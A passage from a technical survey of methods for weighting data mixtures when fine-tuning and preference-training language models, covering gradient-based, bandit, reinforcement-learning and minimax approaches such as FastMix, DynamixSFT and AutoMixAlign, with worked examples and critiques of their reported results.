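For their SFT test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter maths model on eight datasets, including maths, code, dialogue and science. They searched for the mixture weights with a 1.5-billion-parameter general model from the same family. They describe the target as the combined score on two maths benchmarks. A benchmark score has no gradient, so the search presumably used the replacement they recommend, the loss on example solutions.

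| Method | Proxy models trained | Search cost in GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastMix | 1 | 2.2 | 65.4 |
| CLIMB | 64 | 117.4 | 59.9 |
| RegMix | 64 | 115.9 | below 59.9 |

The FastMix search used little more compute than one RegMix proxy run, which took about 1.8 GPU-hours. The 52-fold saving depends on RegMix using 64 runs. Under Ai2's rule of $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ datasets, eight datasets would need 27 runs, or about 49 GPU-hours, which is still 22 times what FastMix used.

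The lead of 5.5 points is harder to explain. All three methods searched for a good mixture of the same eight datasets for the same maths target, and the other two could test many mixtures directly. FastMix also led on coding and science questions, which were not part of the target. One of the four benchmarks, AIME-24, has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the average by 0.8 points. In pretraining, where the average covered 14 benchmarks, FastMix led CLIMB by only 0.7 points.

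Tan and colleagues also tried to optimize benchmark scores directly, by changing the weights slightly and measuring the effect. This rarely converged. Small changes in the weights often don't change which answers are right, so the score stays the same. A developer who wants fewer wrongful refusals, for example, therefore first needs to find a loss that falls when the model refuses less.

### TANDEM and the noise in fine-tuning gradients

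*TANDEM* (2026) falls between FastMix and ScaleBiO. It also compares two copies of the model, but resets the second copy to match the first before every comparison. Both then train for $K$ steps, one on the mixture and the other on the mixture plus the validation set. Each dataset's weight rises or falls with the difference between the two copies' losses on that dataset. If $K=1$, the copies differ by $-\eta\nabla J$, so the loss difference is roughly $-\eta\langle \nabla J, g_i\rangle$, the quantity DoGE uses. With more steps, the curvature of the loss also affects the comparison.

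The extra steps also reduce noise. In the TANDEM experiments, gradients from two different batches agreed less in SFT than in pretraining. In SFT, DoGE's weight updates varied the most from batch to batch, and TANDEM's became steadier as $K$ increased. Without the resets, the two copies drifted far apart in a pretraining test. Once they drift apart, the loss differences reflect much more than the effect of the validation data.

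For SFT, the team fine-tuned the 500-million-parameter Qwen2 on 99 tasks in six categories and averaged three runs. TANDEM reached an average score of 83.3, compared with 82.5 for equal weights, 82.4 for DoGE and 82.7 for the best competing method. It was best or joint best in four of the six categories. DoGE had by far the highest test loss, 0.297 against 0.231 for equal weights, but almost the same average score, so loss was again a poor guide to accuracy.

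A result in the same paper helps to explain why the gain was only 0.8 points. The objective was the sum of the validation losses on the six categories. If the model does equally well on training and validation examples, training on equal weights minimizes that sum, and no other mixture can beat it. Reweighting can help only by correcting for overfitting, and the model saw each example just 1.15 times on average. The effect was larger in a pretraining test where data was scarce and small datasets repeated, with perplexity falling from 31.5 with equal weights to 28.1. This argument for equal weights doesn't apply when the target differs from the training data, as in the tests of ScaleBiO and FastMix. A developer who wants a maths model, for example, has good reason to use unequal weights even if no data repeats.

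### When the weights collapse onto a few sources

Gradient methods can put nearly all the weight on one dataset. In the worked example above, if the first set of inner products stayed the same for ten updates, maths would reach 98% of the weight. In a real run the inner products should change, because a model that trains mostly on maths soon has less to gain from it. But if the weights change faster than the model learns, one dataset can get nearly all the weight before the benefit of training on it shrinks.

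Ivanova and Ablin analysed this race between the weights and the model in 2023. They found that if the model does not change and all the Hessians are equal, the weights converge to whichever source has the best-aligned gradient. With unequal Hessians, any mixture they converge to has at most as many non-zero weights as the model has parameters. That limit mattered in their setting, which gave every training example its own weight in a small linear model. The same race occurs with ten datasets and a billion parameters, but there the limit places no restriction on the mixture.

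They tested the effect on 8,000 images of digits, 90% of which had wrong labels. When the learning rate for the weights was between 0.1 and 100 times that of the model, the method found the correctly labeled images and was nearly as accurate as training on those alone. At higher ratios the weights collapsed, eventually onto a single image. Lower ratios are safer but slower, and a ratio of 0.1 took about 1,000 times as long as a ratio of 100. In a simpler regression test, the weights still collapsed when the multiplicative update was replaced with another way of keeping them positive. The softmax in ScaleBiO, which turns unrestricted numbers into positive shares, therefore probably doesn't prevent collapse either.

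ScaleBiO assigned 95% of the weight to SlimOrca for Qwen and 98.6% to Airoboros for GPT-NeoX-20B. The weights may have collapsed onto one source, or they may be right, since one good source may suffice for a narrow benchmark and both datasets hold far more than the 10,000 examples needed. Retraining Qwen with SlimOrca at 50%, for example, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Tan and colleagues included the penalty on uneven weights to prevent collapse, but report that such penalties are much less effective on industrial data than on clean academic datasets. They instead recommend a hard limit on repetition, such as three times a dataset's original size. This limit protects against overfitting small datasets, but it would not have stopped the weight from concentrating on SlimOrca, which has 518,000 examples.

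### Gradient size, optimizers and parameter subsets

An inner product depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. If the training loss is a sum over the tokens in an answer, a dataset with answers ten times as long can have gradients up to ten times as large, and its inner product grows in proportion. Averaging over tokens removes most of this effect. The search and the final run need to either both sum or both average the loss, or the same weight will have a different effect in each.

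Length caused a more severe failure when Tan and colleagues used short SFT examples as the validation set for pretraining on long texts. The gradients from the short examples and the long texts differed so much that FastMix stopped working. They solved the problem by joining several short examples into sequences about as long as the training texts.

Difficulty also affects gradient size. Gradients are small on a dataset the model has already learned, and stay large on one that is hard or full of wrong answers. Weighting by size is reasonable for the next step, because a larger gradient moves the model further, but a low weight can mean that the model has already learned the dataset rather than that the dataset is irrelevant. Cosine similarity ignores size, so it can give a high weight to a dataset whose gradient points in the right direction even when the model has almost nothing left to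 learn from it.

The optimizer can even change whether a dataset helps or does harm. Suppose the validation gradient is $(1,1)$ and a dataset's gradient is $(3,-1)$. The inner product is 2, so the dataset helps under plain gradient descent. Adam roughly divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size. If those sizes are 10 and 1, the inner product becomes $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$, and the dataset does harm. Tan and colleagues derive their formula for plain gradient descent but allow the model to train with Adam. Including Adam's scaling in the inner product would correct most of this mismatch. ScaleBiO largely avoids the mismatch by comparing the losses of two copies of the model, both trained with a variant of Adam.

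Limited memory often forces a similar compromise over which parameters to include. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and DoGE in its original form keeps one for every dataset. For this reason, the TANDEM team could not run it on a 1-billion-parameter model. Calculating the inner product over only some parameters saves memory but drops terms from the sum. In the example above, the first parameter alone gives 3 and the second alone gives −1. The random blocks in ScaleBiO reduce this risk because they change from step to step and eventually cover the whole model. A fixed subset, such as the small set of added parameters that Qiu and colleagues trained, gives the right derivative if the final run trains the same subset. If the final run trains every parameter, the derivative leaves out most of the parameters that will change.

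## Sampling schedules learned by bandits and reinforcement learning

FastMix and ScaleBiO change their weights many times during a search, and the developer then trains a new model on the single mixture that results. Bandit and reinforcement-learning methods instead change the weights while training the final model. They produce that model and a sequence of weights, with one set for each update. Xu and colleagues describe such a method as a policy, a rule that sets the next weights from the current state of training. A fixed mixture is the special case in which the rule ignores the state.

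### Why the order of the data matters

Suppose a model learns only how long its answers should be. A maths set has 300-word answers and a chat set has 100-word answers. The model starts at 200 words, and each round of training on a dataset moves it halfway to that dataset's length, as gradient descent on a squared error would with a suitable learning rate.

| Order of training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
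|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, maths, chat, chat | 250 | 275 | 188 | 144 |
| Chat, chat, maths, maths | 150 | 125 | 213 | 256 |
| Maths, chat, maths, chat | 250 | 175 | 238 | 169 |
| Both together in every round | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Each dataset supplies half the training in all four runs, so the average weights are identical, but the final models' answer lengths differ by up to 112 words. The conflict between the datasets is milder for a real language model, which can learn to write long answers to maths questions and short ones in conversation.

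Real models show a similar advantage for recent data. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2023) compares six training orders and finds that the ability trained last tends to hold up relatively well. When the first two stages used general and coding data, coding performance suffered noticeably but maths performance did not. In *CLASS-IT* (2025), which used small models, training on datasets one after another consistently worked better than mixing them, and the order seemed to matter less.

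*DYNAMIXSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of training examples within a single collection. It divided each dataset in Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, into thirds by a larger model's loss. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 26.4 on ten benchmarks when it trained on the low-loss examples last, and 25.9 when it trained on them first. Ordinary shuffling scored 26.7 in the paper's main experiments, so neither order clearly improved on shuffling.

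### Datasets as the arms of a bandit

The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and must learn which is best while playing. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but trying them all equally wastes money. In data mixing, each dataset is a machine, or arm, each pull draws a batch or example from it, and the reward measures how useful training on that data is.

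The reward from sampling a dataset changes as the model learns. It also depends on which datasets were sampled earlier, because training on maths now changes how much the model can gain from maths later. A bandit algorithm can track these changes but does not plan for them. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) calls for stronger theoretical guarantees when rewards change over time.

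An early version for pretraining came from Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*. They adapted Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that AutoMixAlign, a method for preference data, also uses. The reward is the current training loss, which the run computes anyway, so the method favours data the model predicts badly. For $K$ datasets, the probability of drawing dataset $i$ is

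$$p_i = (1-K\varepsilon)\frac{e^{\varepsilon \hat R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\varepsilon \hat R_j}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat R_i$ is a moving average of the dataset's loss divided by its sampling probability, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks during training. On The Pile, a 1-billion-parameter model reached the final perplexity of the next best method in 19% fewer steps.

The moving average may explain more of this result than the rewards do. Ordinary Exp3 adds up all past rewards, and the growing total offsets the shrinking $\varepsilon$. A moving average does not keep growing like this, so the formula approaches equal weights whatever the losses are. With the published settings and nearly equal weights, a dataset with a loss of 3 would be drawn only about 3% more often than one with a loss of 2 by the end of the run. The learned weights did move towards equality. The main measure, an unweighted average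 over 22 components, also suits equal weights. However, Albalak and colleagues compared their method only with The Pile's default weights and two versions of DoReMi's, not with equal weights.

### Mixture-of-Skills and its three rewards

Wu, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *MIXTURE-OF-SKILLS*, applied reinforcement learning to SFT. A two-layer scorer network with parameters $\psi$ gives each dataset a sampling probability $p_\psi(i)$. Its input is a list of the available datasets, which normally stays the same throughout a run, so the model's progress affects the probabilities only through the rewards. Every 100 steps, the method draws a batch from each of the $N$ datasets, computes a reward $R_i$, and updates the scorer:

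$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\nabla_\psi \log p_\psi(i).$$

Each gradient points in the direction that makes dataset $i$ more likely, and the reward sets how far the update moves that way. Wu and colleagues base this update on REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. REINFORCE draws its choices from the policy, so with constant rewards the weight eventually concentrates on the best dataset. The update above includes every dataset once, however unlikely the policy is to draw it, so it increases $\sum_i R_i\log p_i$, which for positive rewards is highest when $p_i = R_i/\sum_j R_j$. Constant rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 would give weights of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. This prevents the collapse onto one dataset seen in some gradient methods, but small differences in reward can produce only small differences in weight.

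The first reward is for similarity. If $z_i$ is the average of the model's final-layer activations over a batch from dataset $i$, then

$$R_i^{\mathrm{sim}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{z_i\cdot z_n}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_n\rVert}.$$

Like TaskPGM, this favours datasets that resemble the rest of the collection. The difficulty reward compares the current model $\theta$ with the model before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$, over a batch of $B$ examples:

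$$R_i^{\mathrm{diff}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y_j\mid x_j;\theta)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y_j\mid x_j;\theta_0)}.$$

It favours data whose perplexity (PPL) has fallen the least. That data may be difficult, but it may also have wrong answers, or the model may have known it from the start. *DomainPilot* similarly criticises methods that weight individual examples by loss, because loss doesn't separate noise, difficulty and novelty.

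The third reward accounts for the path of learning by smoothing either of the others:

$$\tilde R_i^{(t)} = 0.9\,R_i^{(t)} + 0.1\,R_i^{(t-1)}.$$

Smoothing slightly favours datasets that also had a high reward at the previous update. It raised the average score in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

Wu and colleagues trained models with 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets (maths, medicine, conversation and traditional language tasks). They averaged the scores on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Their best variant beat the best of three fixed weightings by 0.96, 1.15 and 2.45 points respectively, and training took about 20% longer. Because these gains come from the best of four variants, they look somewhat larger than a developer should expect from a variant chosen in advance.

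The two main rewards led to different mixtures on the 8-billion-parameter model. The difficulty reward raised the weight of maths and lowered that of language tasks, while the similarity reward left both roughly unchanged. With smoothing, the models averaged 63.3 and 63.9, so quite different mixtures can produce similar scores.

Later researchers applied adaptive sampling to other kinds of post-training. *Actor-Curator* (2026) uses a bandit to choose problems for reinforcement learning. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) changes the mixture every few steps while a student model learns from several teachers.

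### DynamixSFT

DynamixSFT returns to a bandit for SFT, but ties the weights to the original dataset proportions, $p_k^{(0)}$. It samples dataset $k$ with probability

$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\frac{p_k^{(0)}e^{\beta Q_k}}{\sum_j p_j^{(0)}e^{\beta Q_j}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

Here $Q_k$ is a smoothed reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly rewards affect the weights, and $\gamma$ is the share of training that the rule always divides equally among the datasets. Shin and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3 and $\beta$ to 4 for their smaller model. The table applies these settings to three datasets with invented rewards.

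| | General | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportion | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Weight before any rewards | 59% | 28% | 14% |
| Smoothed reward | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight after rewards | 34% | 52% | 14% |
| Same rewards without the original proportions | 19% | 52% | 29% |

The equal share has a large effect on tiny datasets. One of Tülu 2's 16 datasets has only 140 examples. That dataset's guaranteed 1.9% of a two-epoch run is about 12,000 draws, or 86 passes over the dataset. The published algorithm does not limit repeats.

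Every 50 steps, the method takes a batch from each dataset, makes a temporary gradient step on it and measures how much the loss falls. The reward is the average over the batch of

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{before}}(x)-L_{\mathrm{after}}(x)}{L_{\mathrm{before}}(x)}.$$

DynamixSFT then undoes the step, rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1 across the datasets, and updates $Q_k \leftarrow 0.95\,Q_k + 0.05\,r_k$. For a small step, the fall in loss is roughly the learning rate times the squared norm of the dataset's own gradient. Gradient-alignment methods compare that gradient with one from a validation set. DynamixSFT needs no validation set, but its reward doesn't measure whether training on a dataset improves performance on other data.

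Shin and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on Tülu 2 and on Tülu 3, which they divided into 19 datasets. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks over three runs.

| Collection and model | Equal weights | Proportional | Best other adaptive method | DynamixSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 1B | 24.8 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Tülu 2, 8B | 46.7 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
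| Tülu 3, 1B | 28.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 56.7 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 63.1 |

DynamixSFT scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than proportional weights, and its scores varied little between runs. The largest improvements were mostly in maths and coding. On Tülu 2, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points on school maths problems but lost 2.0 on MMLU.

The ablations suggest that the rewards may not be responsible for most of this. Without the original proportions in the formula, the smaller model scored 25.9 on Tülu 2, which is worse than using proportional weights. Starting from those proportions but not keeping them in the formula gave 26.3. The weights stayed close to equal throughout the first of these runs. With $\beta=4$, a gap of 0.25 between two smoothed rewards would make one dataset's reward-based weight 2.7 times the other's, so the smoothed rewards must have been nearly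 the same. The obvious missing baseline is a fixed mixture of 70% proportional and 30% equal weights, which the formula gives when all rewards are equal.

Shin and colleagues found that DynamixSFT worked best when it updated every 50 steps, among intervals from 10 to 500. More frequent updates may follow noise, and less frequent ones may react too late. They estimate that the method adds 12.7% more computation, compared with 139% to 760% for three other adaptive methods. Their estimate counts one forward pass per dataset at each update, but the temporary gradient step they describe also needs a backward pass and a second forward pass, which would bring the added computation to about 51%. DynamixSFT would still add the least of the four, though the other estimates may also leave out some computation.

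### What a reward for fast progress favours

In DynamixSFT, the maths reward measures only the loss on maths and the chat reward only the loss on chat, so neither accounts for any harm that training on one does to performance on the other. Shin and colleagues argue that rewarding immediate progress also serves the long term because the falls in loss add up to the total fall over the run, which would hold if every reward measured the same loss.

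The answer-length example shows how this can fail. If maths and chat rounds keep alternating, the model settles into a cycle of 233 words after maths and 167 after chat. Each maths round cuts the squared error on maths by 75%, and each chat round does the same for chat. The rewards keep accumulating even though the model returns to the same point every two rounds. A dataset that the model repeatedly forgets and relearns can therefore look permanently useful.

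Even without forgetting, the different rewards favour different kinds of data:

| Kind of dataset | Training loss as reward | Perplexity ratio as reward | One-step progress as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and easy | High, then low | High, then low | High, then low |
| Hard but learnable | High for a long time | High for a long time | Often low |
| Random answers | High | High until memorized | Positive if the model can memorize the batch |
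| Already learned | Low | High | Low |

Rewarding progress favours new, easy data early in training. If the model masters that data and retains it, the reward falls and the scheduler samples other data, so a long run may lose little. In a short run, the model may never train enough on data it learns slowly. Shin and colleagues also reduce the learning rate linearly towards zero, so, ignoring the short warm-up, the learning rates in the second half of a run add up to only a quarter of the total. Examples sampled in that half each have less influence, although being recent gives them some advantage.

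Fast early progress can be a poor guide to the final result. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) trains AI agents over eight rounds, using situations generated by a teacher model, by the student being trained, or partly by each. By round four, a schedule that put teacher-generated situations first was 8.7 to 13.2 percentage points ahead of a fixed mixture on three benchmarks. A schedule that also moved the student's own situations to later rounds eventually overtook the teacher-first schedule on all three. Starting with teacher-generated situations was sensible, but a scheduler rewarded for immediate progress might have used them for too long.

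An alternative rewards both the speed of progress and the amount left to learn. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* describes D³-MOPD, which multiplies the two. The product is low for data the student has nearly mastered and for data on which it has stopped improving. This reward would still undervalue data that helps only after a delay.

### A policy learned from recorded runs

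Reinforcement learning can account for delayed benefits by estimating the future rewards of each choice. *Data Mixing Agent* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on recorded runs and then reuses it to guide new ones. The paper studies continual pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model on a new field, such as maths, while trying to preserve its general abilities.

They first generated 384 paths of up to 80 mixtures each, using an algorithm that favoured paths that changed gradually, moved towards maths and differed from earlier paths. They also included many poor paths. They trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch along each path and tested it after every change of mixture on 500 general questions and 500 maths problems. The reward is the change since the previous test in the average log-probability of the correct answers. Because every test uses the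 same questions, the rewards add up to the total improvement, apart from any discount on later rewards.

The policy is a transformer with 2.1 million parameters that outputs the next mixture based on past mixtures and test results. It first learns to imitate the 96 paths that best fit the hand-written criteria. Conservative Q-learning then estimates the total reward that would follow each mixture. The 384 paths cover only a small part of the possible choices, so an ordinary estimate could be far too high for untested ones. The conservative version lowers its estimates for random mixtures relative to recorded ones.

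Yang and colleagues used the policy to train three 3-billion-parameter models that had started from different collections of general web text. The table shows average scores on 12 benchmarks when the policy controlled just two weights, one for general text and one for maths.

| Original general text | RegMix | Imitation only | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, used to train the policy | 44.0 | 45.0 | 47.0 |
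| FineWeb-Edu | 43.8 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Nemotron-CC | 44.1 | 44.1 | 45.8 |

The policy kept a little over half of its lead over RegMix on text it had not trained on. Reinforcement learning added between 0.3 and 2.1 points over imitation. With FineWeb-Edu, imitating paths that fit a few hand-written rules produced nearly all of the gain.

The policy learned to start with more general text, increase maths rapidly, and then add back some general text towards the end. Its final weights were close to RegMix's fixed weights, so comparing only those would hide most of the difference between the two methods. The runs also used different amounts of each kind of text, so the gain may not come from order alone.

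The same policy also transferred from maths to code without retraining. It averaged 46.3 across eight general and two coding benchmarks, compared with 44.9 for RegMix weights chosen for code. On the two coding benchmarks alone, the policy averaged 28.1, ahead of RegMix's 26.4 but behind the 32.6 from training only on code.

Recording the paths took 1,996 GPU-hours, about as much as one of the final maths runs, and a developer could spread that compute over every later use. Yang and colleagues did not test SFT, and they expect the policy to transfer less well to fields far from the original data, such as medicine. The policy also assigns weights to 26 topics within each kind of text, so a developer with 17 named instruction sets would first have to sort their examples by topic. Learning a new policy for SFT would take far more compute, because each recorded run would have to fine-tune a capable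 model. At 28 GPU-hours per run, the average in the ADMIRE-BayesOpt experiments, 384 fine-tuning runs would take nearly 11,000 GPU-hours, not counting the tests along each path.

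## Weighting preference datasets

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models trained to reproduce text. DPO compares two answers, and its loss is a poorer guide to the mixture. Every dataset starts with the same DPO loss, so a rule that favours high losses cannot distinguish between datasets at first. A low loss later in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because the margin between two answers can grow while both become less likely (*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, 2026). With $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of −10 for the preferred answer and −40 for the rejected one give a loss of only 0.05, although the preferred answer is now 22,000 times less probable than when training began.

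Preference datasets can also conflict with each other. The preferred response may be a refusal in a safety dataset but a full answer in a helpfulness dataset. Even datasets on unrelated topics can conflict. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on code preferences alone. Its score on the HumanEval coding benchmark rose from 57.9% to 70.7%, but its score on a set of science questions fell from 55.0% to 45.1%.

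The labels are noisy as well. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, an independent reward model agreed with the labelled preference for only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements may be the reward model's errors. If a quarter of a dataset's labels were wrong at random, no model could average a loss below 0.56 on new pairs, compared with 0.10 if 2% were wrong. A rule that gives more weight to datasets with higher losses would therefore keep favouring the noisier dataset. Preferences also differ in strength, and standard DPO uses the same $\beta$ for a slight preference as for a strong one. *MixDPO* (2026) replaces this constant with a probability distribution, but does not weight datasets.

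### AutoMixAlign and the minimax problem

Minimax methods try to make a model's worst result as good as possible. The best-known version, group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), shifts weight during training towards whichever group of data has the highest loss, so noisy data can end up with most of the weight. DoReMi reduced this problem in pretraining by using excess loss instead. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to DPO.

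Their method first trains a specialist model $\theta_i$ on each preference dataset $D_i$. It then trains one generalist $\theta$ to match every specialist on that specialist's own data. If $\ell(\theta,z)$ is the DPO loss on pair $z$, the goal is

$$\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_i,z)\big]\le 0 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Finding such a model directly is impractical, so Corrado and colleagues minimize the largest violation instead. A violation counts as zero once the generalist has matched the specialist. But a random batch doesn't show whether the average over the whole dataset has reached zero, and clipping the batch average would bias the gradient. They therefore clip each pair separately:

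$$E_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\{\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_i,z),\,0\}.$$

This makes the target stricter. If the generalist's loss is 0.3 above the specialist's on one pair and 0.3 below it on another, the original condition holds, but the clipped average is 0.15.

The last step introduces the weights. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. Minimizing the largest $E_i$ is therefore the same as solving

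$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_iE_i(\theta), \qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The model is trained to lower the weighted sum, while the weights increase on the datasets where it lags furthest behind. The excess loss removes label noise only if the specialist has not memorized the wrong labels. Memorization is a risk here because each specialist trains for three epochs on the same pairs that later set the generalist's targets.

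### Reweighting and resampling

Corrado and colleagues give two algorithms for this problem. Both keep an internal set of shares $q_i$, initially equal, and use the weights

$$w_i=(1-c)\,q_i+\frac{c}{k}.$$

With $c=0.1$, a tenth of the weight is always spread evenly across the datasets. The reweighting version samples every dataset equally often, multiplies each dataset's clipped excess loss by $w_i$, and updates the shares by $q_i\leftarrow q_ie^{E_i}$, then rescales them to sum to one. The resampling version draws a pair from dataset $i$ with probability $w_i$ and updates the shares with the Exp3 bandit algorithm, $q_i\leftarrow q_ie^{E_i/q_i}$, rescaling them in the same way.

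Exp3 divides by a probability because a bandit algorithm gets a result only for the arm it pulls. If it pulls an arm one time in ten, counting each result ten times makes the long-run total correct. The table shows two updates for each version, using the same invented excess losses. Real losses would change much less from one training step to the next.

| | Helpfulness | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
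| Starting weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First excess loss | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting, after first update | 28% | 31% | 41% |
| Resampling, after first update | 19% | 25% | 56% |
| Second excess loss | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reweighting, after second update | 29% | 34% | 37% |
| Resampling, after second update | 30% | 36% | 34% |

Resampling changes the weights faster because dividing by a share of one third triples the exponent. Once the model has nearly caught up on safety, both versions move weight back to the other datasets.

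Dividing by $q_i$ also changes where the weights settle. A training batch holds 256 pairs, so with two or three datasets nearly every batch includes all of them. The average excess loss in a batch then needs no correction, and the division gives an extra boost to datasets with small shares. Under the published rule, the shares stop moving when $E_i/q_i$ is the same for every dataset, so they are proportional to the excess losses. With constant excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, resampling would settle at about 73% and 27%, while reweighting would move to 95% and 5%, the limit set by $c$. The published version of resampling therefore doesn't quite solve the minimax problem.

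Corrado and colleagues prove that resampling approaches the minimax solution on convex problems, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof assumes that the algorithm uses one dataset per step, spreads half the weight evenly across the datasets, and uses ordinary losses instead of clipped excess losses, so it doesn't cover the algorithm they used on language models.

### Results on Zephyr 7B

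The experiments start from the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and combine datasets for helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. Standard DPO uses proportional weights, and merging averages the specialists with equal weights. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
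| Standard DPO | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Merging | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

AutoMixAlign had the highest average in every setup. Its headline improvement of 9.42 points is reweighting's lead over equal sampling on all three kinds of data. Reweighting's lead over standard DPO on the same data was only 3.43 points. With helpfulness and harmlessness data, equal sampling came within 0.6 points of both versions of AutoMixAlign. Merging also improves with better weights. In the first setup, a merge with 75% of the helpfulness specialist scored 40.43, slightly above resampling.

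Equal sampling did badly on all three because its coding scores fell sharply. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, its score fell from 49.9% before DPO to 27.7%. Corrado and colleagues also tested AutoMixAlign's two main changes separately. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for resampling and the second is for reweighting.

| | Ordinary loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
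| Equal weights | 44.96 | 52.05 / 52.61 |
| Adaptive weights | 51.42 / 52.61 | 53.18 / 54.38 |

Clipping or adaptive weights alone recovers most of the gain. This makes sense if the main problem was overfitting to the coding pairs, since clipping stops training on pairs the model has already learned and adaptive weights reduce training on them. Without clipping, the resampled model's loss on coding pairs was below the specialist's after half an epoch, and the resampled model ended with a lower MBPP score than the starting model.

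The benefit of adding adaptive weights to clipping is less certain. They added 1.1 points with resampling and 1.8 with reweighting, but Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model per method. Resampling and reweighting are almost the same procedure when the weights are equal, yet the two equal-weight models scored 13.9% and 9.7% on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness.

Corrado and colleagues also trained models with the weights fixed at their averages from the resampling run. The model scored 54.09 when the fixed weights multiplied the loss, almost as high as with adaptive reweighting, but only 50.70 when they served as sampling probabilities. Either noise between runs is large, or how a run applies the weights matters as much as their values.

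Another test, designed to show where reweighting wastes data, used 11 nominal datasets: one with 10,000 safety pairs and ten identical copies of a set of 250 coding pairs. Reweighting draws equally from all 11, so one epoch uses only about 1,136 safety pairs but includes each coding pair about 45 times. Resampling quickly raised the share of safety data and reached almost 100% non-toxic answers, while reweighting peaked at 90%. The case is artificial, but a collection with one large safety set and many small skill sets could have the same problem.

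AutoMixAlign takes about twice as many training steps as standard DPO, regardless of the number of datasets, because the specialists together pass over all the data once per epoch and the generalist does the same. A developer could use the same compute to train one model on the proportional mixture and another on the equal mixture, then keep the better one. AutoMixAlign would still beat that model by 4.7 to 6.3 points in the first setup and 2.2 to 3.4 in the third, but by less than a point in the second. The specialists can train in parallel, and a related method, ExcessMTL, doesn't need them because it estimates excess losses from the curvature of the generalist's loss.

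### The weight as a Lagrange multiplier

In most of the methods covered so far, a large weight means that a dataset appears to help with the objective. In a minimax problem it means that the dataset is holding back the worst result. To see this, rewrite the problem with a single limit $t$ on every excess loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad E_i(\theta)\le t \;\text{ for every } i.$$

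Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best achievable $t$ would fall if that limit were slightly looser. If the excess losses are convex and smooth near the solution, the multipliers are the minimax weights, and they satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i=1, \qquad \sum_i w_i\nabla E_i(\theta)=0, \qquad w_i\,(E_i(\theta)-t)=0.$$

The last condition gives zero weight to every dataset whose excess loss is below the maximum. The second condition makes the weighted gradients of the remaining datasets sum to zero.

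For example, take a model with one parameter and excess losses of $\theta^2$ for helpfulness, $4(1-\theta)^2$ for safety and $\tfrac12(\theta-\tfrac12)^2$ for coding. The worst excess loss is lowest at $\theta=\tfrac23$, where helpfulness and safety both have an excess loss of 0.44 and coding has 0.01. The weights are 67% for helpfulness, 33% for safety and 0% for coding. Loosening the helpfulness target by 0.01 would lower the worst excess loss by about 0.0067, while the same change for safety would lower it by about 0.0033. Safety has half the weight of helpfulness because its loss is twice as steep at that point and the weighted gradients must cancel.

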